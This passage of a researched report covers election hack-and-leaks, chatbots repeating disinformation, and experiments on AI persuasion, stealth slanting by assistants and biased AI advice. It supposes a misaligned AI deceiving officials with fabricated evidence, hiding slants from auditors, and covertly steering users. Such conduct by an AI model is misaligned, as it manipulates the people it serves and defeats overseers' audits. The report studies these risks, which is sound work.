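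Then, within hours on 7 October, the US government publicly blamed Russia for the hacking, the *Washington Post* published a recording of Donald Trump boasting about groping women, and, less than an hour later, WikiLeaks released the first of Podesta's emails. It released more almost every day until the election.

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the fullest case that the leaks mattered in *Cyberwar* (2018). Jamieson argues that the leaks gave journalists a steady supply of damaging stories about Clinton just when the recording would otherwise have dominated the news. Moderators also used the stolen material in two televised debates. In one, they asked about Clinton's remark in a private speech that politicians need both a public and a private position. Survey data in the book link watching these debates to a stronger belief that Clinton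 said one thing in public and another in private. Trump won the three decisive states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so a small effect would have been enough. Jamieson concludes that Russian interference probably changed the result, while accepting that nobody can prove it.

Sceptics reply that the timing does not fit well. Harry Enten pointed out on FiveThirtyEight in December 2016 that public interest in WikiLeaks peaked in early October, while Clinton's poll numbers were rising, and that her numbers kept rising for about two weeks. Her numbers might have risen more after the recording without the leaks, but that is a guess. Enten judged that the leaks could have contributed to Clinton's defeat and that the evidence supports no firmer conclusion.

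Better polling would not settle the matter, because the leaks reached the whole country through ordinary news and left no comparable group of voters who missed them. They also overlapped with the recording, the debates and a 28 October letter from FBI director James Comey announcing new steps in the investigation of Clinton's private email server. The server had nothing to do with the Russian hacking, but many voters may have confused the two. Between July and September, before the Podesta emails came out, Gallup found that the word "email" already dominated Americans' accounts of what they had heard about Clinton.

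### The Macron leak of 2017

The following year, hackers stole emails from Emmanuel Macron's French presidential campaign. They dumped several gigabytes of files online on the evening of Friday 5 May, less than two days before the final vote. American far-right accounts and WikiLeaks spread links to the files. In 2025, France formally blamed the GRU for the hack.

The leak had little visible effect. Macron had about 62% support in the last polls and won with 66%. His opponent, Marine Le Pen, had done badly in a televised debate two days before the leak, and any support he gained from that may have hidden a loss from the leak. But he led by more than 20 points, so losing several points would not have changed the winner.

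The circumstances in France were also much less favourable to the hackers than those in the United States. French law bans campaigning from midnight on the Friday before a vote, and the electoral commission asked news outlets not to publish the contents. French journalists had no time to search thousands of mostly dull messages, whereas American reporters had months to find stories in the documents and editors willing to run them. Macron's team had expected an attack and said that it had planted false documents to confuse the thieves. Minutes before the ban began, it issued a statement warning that the files mixed real documents with fakes. Any of these circumstances could explain the difference, and two elections are too few to show which did.

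An AI that could only send messages could not steal documents itself, but one that already handled an organisation's correspondence would not need to. It could forward a genuine, damaging email to a reporter, and the effect would then depend on what the reporter did with it.

### Chatbots repeat a fake video

Storm-1516 returned to American elections on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. A video, probably made with AI, showed a man who claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, and falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. The real former student said the man in the video was someone else, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). The video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The research company Graphika linked it to Storm-1516, which had made a similar false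 accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024.

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several widely used AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, the AI summary above Google's search results and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false accusation, and the Google summary cited pages that did not mention it. Jessica Brandt describes the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* and argues that a claim gains an authority from being a chatbot's answer that it would not have in a social media post. In laundering terms, the chatbot does the layering without being paid.

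NewsGuard tested the tools' answers but did not measure how many voters asked. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) reports that Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988. So the video did not decide the race, though it may have lost him some votes.

Chatbots usually do better than this. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that they left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. But NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every story in the test, whereas a chatbot searching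 for news of a day-old video may find little except the accusation.

### The Pravda network and gaps in the sources

Researchers disagree about whether Russia is deliberately exploiting this weakness. The dispute centres on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Moscow-based websites that publish pro-Kremlin claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) estimates that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the sites. NewsGuard concluded that the network instead floods the web so that its claims enter chatbots' training data or search results, a tactic known as LLM grooming (an LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind chatbots). When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about the network's claims in early 2025, 33% of the answers repeated them.

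Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots on 13 questions, only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all of those citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. They think chatbots cite the network because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

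Later tests produced very different numbers. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions about Ukraine to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even on subjects that Russian propaganda was promoting, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with the Kremlin's account. The Global Disinformation Index, which assesses news sites for disinformation risk, asked only about data voids. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of those answers, and Claude in 28%.

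These results are compatible because the tests covered different topics. Chatbots seldom repeat Russian claims about well-reported events, but they often do when nobody else has written about the subject. One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It had not, so mainstream outlets had nothing to report, but Russian state media announced the capture. Mistral gave one answer that the village had fallen and another that there was no evidence of it.

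The Volnoye case also weakens the distinction between grooming and data voids. Anyone who invents an event is at first the only source on it, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Governments should respond differently to the Pravda network depending on whether it intends to influence chatbots, but an AI that could publish web pages could use the method either way.

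Blocking known propaganda sites may not solve the problem. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, they almost disappeared from its search results, but about as many answers agreed with the false claims as before. The test covered only 34 matched pairs of answers. Reliable coverage seems to help more. Morgan Wack, who led the DCWeekly study, told NPR that AI tools make more errors where dubious sources are plentiful and good ones are scarce, and that once fact-checks enter a model's training data, they can greatly improve its answers.

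Data voids also limit how many people such a claim can reach, because usually few people ask about a subject that no news outlet covers. Breaking news is an exception. In the first hours after the Talarico video appeared, many Texans had a reason to ask about it, and almost nobody had published an answer yet.

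## How persuasive AI is in conversation

An AI in a conversation can ask why someone holds a view, answer that reason, and then answer the reply, whereas a planted story reaches everyone in much the same form. Researchers have tested this more than 100,000 times, mostly by paying people to chat with a model instructed to change their minds.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 19 large language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 and explained their rating. Most then talked with a model that argued for the policy, while others read a single AI-written message or served as a control group. Everyone then rated their agreement again.

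The average version of the AI raised agreement by 9.4 points on the agreement scale, which is different from the share of people who changed sides. A 10-point effect could mean that everyone moved from 50 to 60, or that one person in five moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move. Conversations worked better than single messages, and part of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers varied the models to see what made them persuasive. The largest gains, up to 51%, came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers adjust how it responds. One effective method used a reward model, a second AI that had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies tended to persuade. At each turn, it scored 12 or 20 possible replies and chose the one it rated most persuasive. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made almost no difference.

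With a reward model, Llama-8B, a small open model, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model of that size and run it on a good home computer, so a developer's safeguards on its largest models would not stop a determined user from getting a persuasive AI.

Model size mattered less. The researchers estimated that training with ten times more computing power would add 1.6 points, while OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 added 3.5.

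Personalisation helped less than model size, post-training or instructions. Some models received the participant's opinion and reasons, or details such as age, education and party. Earlier debates run by Francesco Salvi and colleagues had suggested that personalisation mattered more, because GPT-4 had an advantage over human opponents when it received basic facts about them. Perhaps personal details add little once a model can respond to what someone says.

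Newer models are also persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four models from 2025 with a video of a human advocate on the issue of college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The models raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which used an older model, found no such gap.

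The comparison favours the AI in one respect, the length of its message. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words, which would take about four minutes to say aloud.

### Facts, true or not

*Levers* tested eight sets of instructions for the model, and the most effective was to use facts and evidence. This was 27%, or about 2.3 points, more persuasive than simply instructing the model to persuade. It also did better than storytelling, appeals to moral values and drawing out the person's own views first. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all versions of the AI, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

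An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of two professionals, rated 81% of the claims as more true than false. However, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, given the model, training and instructions, raised agreement by 15.9 points. They contained 22 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained about 6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

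The errors themselves don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The errors may occur because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of true ones.

Arguing for false claims does not make AI much less persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models substantially raised or lowered belief, depending on which side they argued, and participants rated the AI as more informative when it promoted the theory. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theory, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theory. These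 safeguards work against a human who misuses a model, but they offer less protection against a misaligned AI, which might not follow the instruction.

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why by removing possible causes one at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale after the standard conversation, but by only 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate. In a second experiment, a single message written for the participant achieved about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

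These results support the idea that facts matter, but not necessarily that more facts are better. When told to be brief, the AI made 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, and belief fell by 13.8 points, at least as much as before. That comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so it could have missed a modest loss of persuasiveness.

In another exception, Chen, Kalla and Le found that the fact-based instructions that had worked best in the *Levers* study reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and made little difference to the other models. Newer models may already use plenty of facts without being asked, but that would not explain why GPT-4.1 became less persuasive.

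### AI against expert humans

Until recently, AI was no more persuasive than people. IBM's debating system could not match professional debaters in 2021. A review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average (summarised in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give human persuaders the best possible chance. They studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated one of ten UK policies, and a website then matched them with a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes and had six exchanges.

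The human persuaders were ordinary members of an online survey panel, the top performers in a three-week tournament of 1,154 people, elite debaters, and canvassers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

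The table gives each group's effect on agreement compared with the neutral chat, and the AI's lead over that group. Both are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
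| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

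Even the best human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

The AI was therefore about 1.5 times as effective as the elite debaters. This is a clear lead, but takeover scenarios that rely on superpersuasion may require a much larger one.

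### Why the lead vanished at human speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. At their pace, the debaters would have needed more than eight minutes to write a reply of the AI's average length.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore added an AI that had to write messages of human length and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

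The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower each, and how well it understood them about 7 points lower. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims was strongly correlated with persuasiveness, and after controlling for it, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and humans. The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it supplied more information, not because it had unusual charm or insight into the person.

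This is strong evidence, but the restriction changed several things at once. A person who waits a minute and a half for two sentences has more time to think of objections. The slower AI also seemed more human to people, which may matter. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people chatted with an AI that disagreed with them about matters such as when to exercise. Some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

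Even if the number of claims is the whole explanation, nobody knows why making more claims is more persuasive. Each fact might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that persuades a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. They are poor at judging whether the arguments are accurate, since how much participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

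The AI's advantage may therefore be smaller in a phone call, where nobody can take in 294 words in a second, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested only text. Even if an AI were only as persuasive as a human in each conversation, it would still have an advantage because it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

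Some of the effect remained, which suggests that participants had not simply been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But 1.9 points is a small effect for a 14-minute conversation. An AI trying to influence a decision would do better to talk to people shortly before they made it, or to talk to them repeatedly, though the experiment did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

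### Getting people to act

For an AI seeking power, what people do matters more than their opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested persuasion's effect on behavior by giving each participant a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves.

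Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since it raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. The canvassers worked through a chat window rather than face to face. The researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated then.

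In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The models did not reveal this aim. Participants who agreed to sign had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and accept emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

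In the first experiment, with 8,000 responses, people who had talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than those who had discussed a neutral topic. In the second, with 9,950 responses, the gap was 19.7 points. The second experiment used newer models, some different petitions and instructions designed to produce action, so it is unclear which of these changes widened the gap.

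The effect was much weaker on a task that took more effort. Participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation, and the AI added an average of 2.3 clicks. That increase depended on a single petition, about child poverty.

#### Persuasion and mobilisation

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few comparisons, a moderate or strong relationship could have gone undetected, especially as the strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced.

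Presenting facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the smallest increase of any strategy, even though facts were among the best ways to change opinions. Helping people make a concrete plan to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. A model that could combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

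The researchers explain the difference by distinguishing persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act. The effects on opinion were concentrated among participants who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among those who did. Supporters have little left to learn about the cause but may not have had an easy opportunity or an immediate reason to sign.

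An AI that wanted people to take a particular action could look for those who already sympathised and ask them, without having to convert opponents or shift public opinion. But sympathisers' willingness to sign a petition is a poor guide to whether they would agree to acts that are illegal or require sacrifice.

The AI's lead in changing opinions in the expert study seems to come from giving more facts, but that may not explain the donations. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven influences the researchers asked about, and the gap was largest for helping them plan how to act. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

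### From paid surveys to ordinary life

Participants in the Hackenburg experiments earned about £12 an hour, and talking with the AI was part of the job. Such long conversations may be hard to bring about outside a survey, as 2025 work by Chen and colleagues suggested. If, for example, only one person in a hundred agreed to talk with the AI, and each of them moved by 12.9 points, the average shift across everyone it approached would be about 0.1 points.

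Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive a message is and too little on how many people receive it. Audience size can vary much more than persuasiveness. In the expert study, replacing a champion debater with an AI raised the effect of a conversation by about half, whereas a message can reach ten people or ten million.

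An AI assistant already has people's attention, but they usually open it to get something else done. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an eight-week field experiment in which arguments slipped into such conversations moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation.

How much a chatbot changes people's views also depends on the subject. Many people have no settled view on the policies in these experiments, but most Americans had firm opinions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot argued for Harris with likely Trump voters for about six minutes and moved them 3.9 points towards her. This effect is well below the average for policies in the *Levers* study, though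 Tadepalli notes that it is several times that of a typical political advertisement.

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, its effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also doubts that AI's persuasive ability will easily become real influence. The lack of visible effects is good evidence against a large shift in mass opinion, but weaker evidence against smaller effects, since nobody would notice a change of 0.1 points in a national poll or a few hundred extra people persuaded to sign something.

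In the experiments, also, no one but the participant could argue against the AI. In an election, a rival campaign would reply, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse conspiracy beliefs that an AI had created. If both sides had equally persuasive AI, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that supply the models, because those companies can decide which positions the models will argue for. A misaligned AI that both sides relied on could have similar power.

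People also need to know what an AI said before they can rebut it. Opponents can answer a television advertisement the same day because it is public, but they cannot see a private chat. In the conspiracy experiment, the researchers knew whom the AI had misled and could correct them, but a real opponent could rarely do this.

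## Influence from an assistant people already use

Whoever controls an assistant that millions of people use every day could try to change their opinions by slanting its ordinary answers. The one in control could be the company that runs it, a single employee, or a misaligned AI acting on its own.

A crude version of this happened on 14 May 2025, when for a few hours Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, kept bringing up the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then went on to discuss attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Users noticed straight away. When one asked why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, according to an AFP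 report carried by Space Daily.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation and that users don't normally see. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admits that the change got round its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

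According to the company, one unapproved edit changed what Grok told people across a platform. The change was easy to detect because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations and posted its answers in public. A private assistant that waited for a suitable moment would be harder to detect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built such an assistant for the eight-week field experiment mentioned earlier.

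### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The experiment compared stealth persuasion, which slips arguments into conversations about other things, with overt persuasion, which argues openly for a position. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them joined a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other features of commercial assistants. After participants had used the platform normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

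For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It could bring up UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation already touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or automation. The other two groups used the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

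The hidden arguments had a good chance of persuading people about universal basic income (UBI) because few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from both parties have backed similar ideas, and it fits into many everyday conversations about money and work.

The researchers measured opinions with three questions. They also treated the answers to one of these, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as votes in an imaginary ballot, and counted neutral answers as votes against. The table shows the shift towards the side the AI argued for, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

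| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Imaginary vote (pp) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect on opinion barely reached statistical significance, in a test that looked only for movement in the intended direction. The 1-point shift in the vote is not distinguishable from zero. Seven weekly surveys, each with one question on UBI, also showed no detectable effect and no sign that the arguments' influence accumulated over time.

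The tenfold gap partly reflects timing. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last read about UBI weeks before the final survey. The stealth effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous week. The researchers chose these groups afterwards, and their members may differ from other users, so the comparison is only suggestive.

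### Few openings, and little effect when they came

The assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks just a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never encountered UBI. The researchers estimate that reaching the other 60% would have taken 11 more weeks without these additions.

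An assistant would have fewer chances to influence users on most political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla also cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from a week in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

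At a rate of one conversation in 10,000, an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day would receive 10,000 requests a day for advice on how to vote. The researchers expect people who discuss politics with a chatbot to be unusually engaged and therefore hard to persuade. People who ask how to vote seem less likely to be hard to persuade, since they have presumably not decided.

The shortage of openings explains only part of the result. When the researchers adjusted for people who never received an argument for the assigned side, the estimate doubled to 0.068 SD, which is still less than a fifth of the overt effect. People whose earlier habits suggested plenty of openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their opinions moved no further. The arguments were also short, with sentences about UBI totaling a median of 54 words per conversation,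 compared with 212 from the overt chatbot. The small effect of these short arguments fits evidence from survey experiments that an AI persuades by supplying a lot of information.

Users in the stealth group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to think the assistant was biased (by 0.12 SD) or trying to persuade them (0.13 SD), and slightly less willing to keep using it. Yet their trust in the platform and the number of messages they sent did not detectably change, so this suspicion did the operator little harm within the eight weeks.

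Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have a large effect, which would make it easier to catch. They also note that outsiders could audit a chatbot by sending it the same questions repeatedly and looking for new political slants. Such audits would work less well against a misaligned AI that recognised the test questions and answered them without a slant.

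The experiment does not set an upper limit on an assistant's influence, because it changed only the assistant's instructions and did not use the extra training that made models more persuasive in the *Levers* study. It also could not measure how much years of use, or the emotional attachment some users form, would add. However, participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which probably gave the assistant more chances to influence them than ordinary use would.

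### When the user raises the subject

An assistant does not need to bring up a subject that people are already asking about. Before the UBI experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran a pilot in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It argued to some participants that social media is good for mental health, without disclosing that it had been told to. It steered web searches towards favourable studies and did not volunteer any harms. It gave others a balanced account.

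People who used the slanted assistant ended up 0.168 SD more favourable to social media than people who used the balanced one. This is nearly half the effect of the overt conversation about UBI, even though the slanted assistant never declared a side. The difference had shrunk to 0.101 SD after three weeks and was no longer detectable after about nine. The assistant's selection of evidence apparently also weakened people's belief that scientists consider social media harmful. This belief was among the views that moved most, and it stayed about 0.1 SD lower for eight weeks.

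The researchers did not preregister the pilot, meaning they did not publish their planned analysis in advance. Participants raised the subject because they were paid to, so the pilot measures the effect of a slanted answer once somebody asks, but not how often people would ask. The opportunities for influence are greatest on subjects people ask about for their own reasons, such as money and work, which came up in 4.5% of conversations on the platform.

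### What one percentage point could change

Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum on UBI, and without any interference 4.96 million would vote Yes and 5.04 million No. A shift of 1 percentage point moves 100,000 voters from No to Yes, so Yes wins by 120,000 votes instead of losing by 80,000. If only 4 million people had supported UBI before the shift, Yes would still lose, by 4.1 million votes to 5.9 million.

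This assumes that every voter uses the slanted assistant. If three in ten do, it moves 30,000 votes, and No still wins the close referendum by 20,000. The assistant could then reverse the result only if the original margin was below 60,000 votes, or 0.6 pp. (There is no need to subtract the users who never encounter the subject, because the experiment's average already includes them.)

The 1-point figure is very uncertain, and it comes from an assistant that argued against whatever each person already thought. A campaign for Yes would push everyone the same way, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

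### Advice on what to choose

Slanted advice has had much larger effects when people ask an AI to help them choose. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that AI advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option raised preference for it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

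A larger experiment had a similar result. About 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%, according to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

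These effects are probably larger than the one on UBI because people had no settled preference between two funds or four fitness trackers, had come to the AI for advice, and chose soon afterwards. The researchers also designed the scenarios, and people may take more care over their own affairs.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI can influence what people do with real money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that people considered AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donated about the same amount to charity after talking to an AI, a human or nobody. In the expert study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, an AI instructed to raise money did increase donations, so the adviser's goal may explain the difference.

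In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending. If millions of households consulted the same model, a small change in its usual advice could affect the economy even if none of the advice was false.

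### An adviser who is usually right

Officials also take advice from AI. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* cites a study by Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT, as evidence that ministers use chatbots to structure their ideas and organise information. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that officials would believe a misaligned AI in this position because it had so often been right, even if it were not eloquent.

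In the essay's scenario, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state later has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. After that, the politician listens to the AI. Later, the AI falsely claims that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. A think-tank report and many letters from constituents seem to confirm the claim, but AI produced or amplified them. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the AI provides the weakest it can find.

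This claim looks no different from the many surprising ones that turned out to be true. Checking everything takes time, and according to the essay, officials who distrust a very capable AI would probably lose out to rivals who rely on it. The essay's argument is that an AI could get most people to do something a little outside what they would normally consider, such as dropping a trusted colleague, not that people would believe anything at all.

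The argument assumes an AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely. It also assumes that competing AIs either collude in the lie or cannot expose it.

Human technical advisers are often biased too, which is a reason to doubt that a biased assistant would gain much power. Advisers may exaggerate the dangers in their own field or have political leanings, and politicians sometimes trust them too much. Democracies have survived this, partly because politicians hear from several advisers and can allow for each one's interests.

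A human expert usually advises a few people, who mostly decide for themselves whether to believe the advice. One AI model could advise thousands of offices at once. It could also summarise the documents and conversations that officials would otherwise use to check its claims.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether officials will still be able to judge the advice. If they can follow the reasoning and consult a rival source, a misaligned AI is much like another biased expert. If events move too fast or become too complicated for that, officials will have to defer to whichever adviser seems most competent, and its persuasiveness will hardly matter.

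### Professionals who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated output. Dratsch and colleagues tested for it by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Dratsch's team had invented the product and its suggestions, so the study shows how doctors respond to advice they think comes from an AI, but not how often a real system misleads them.

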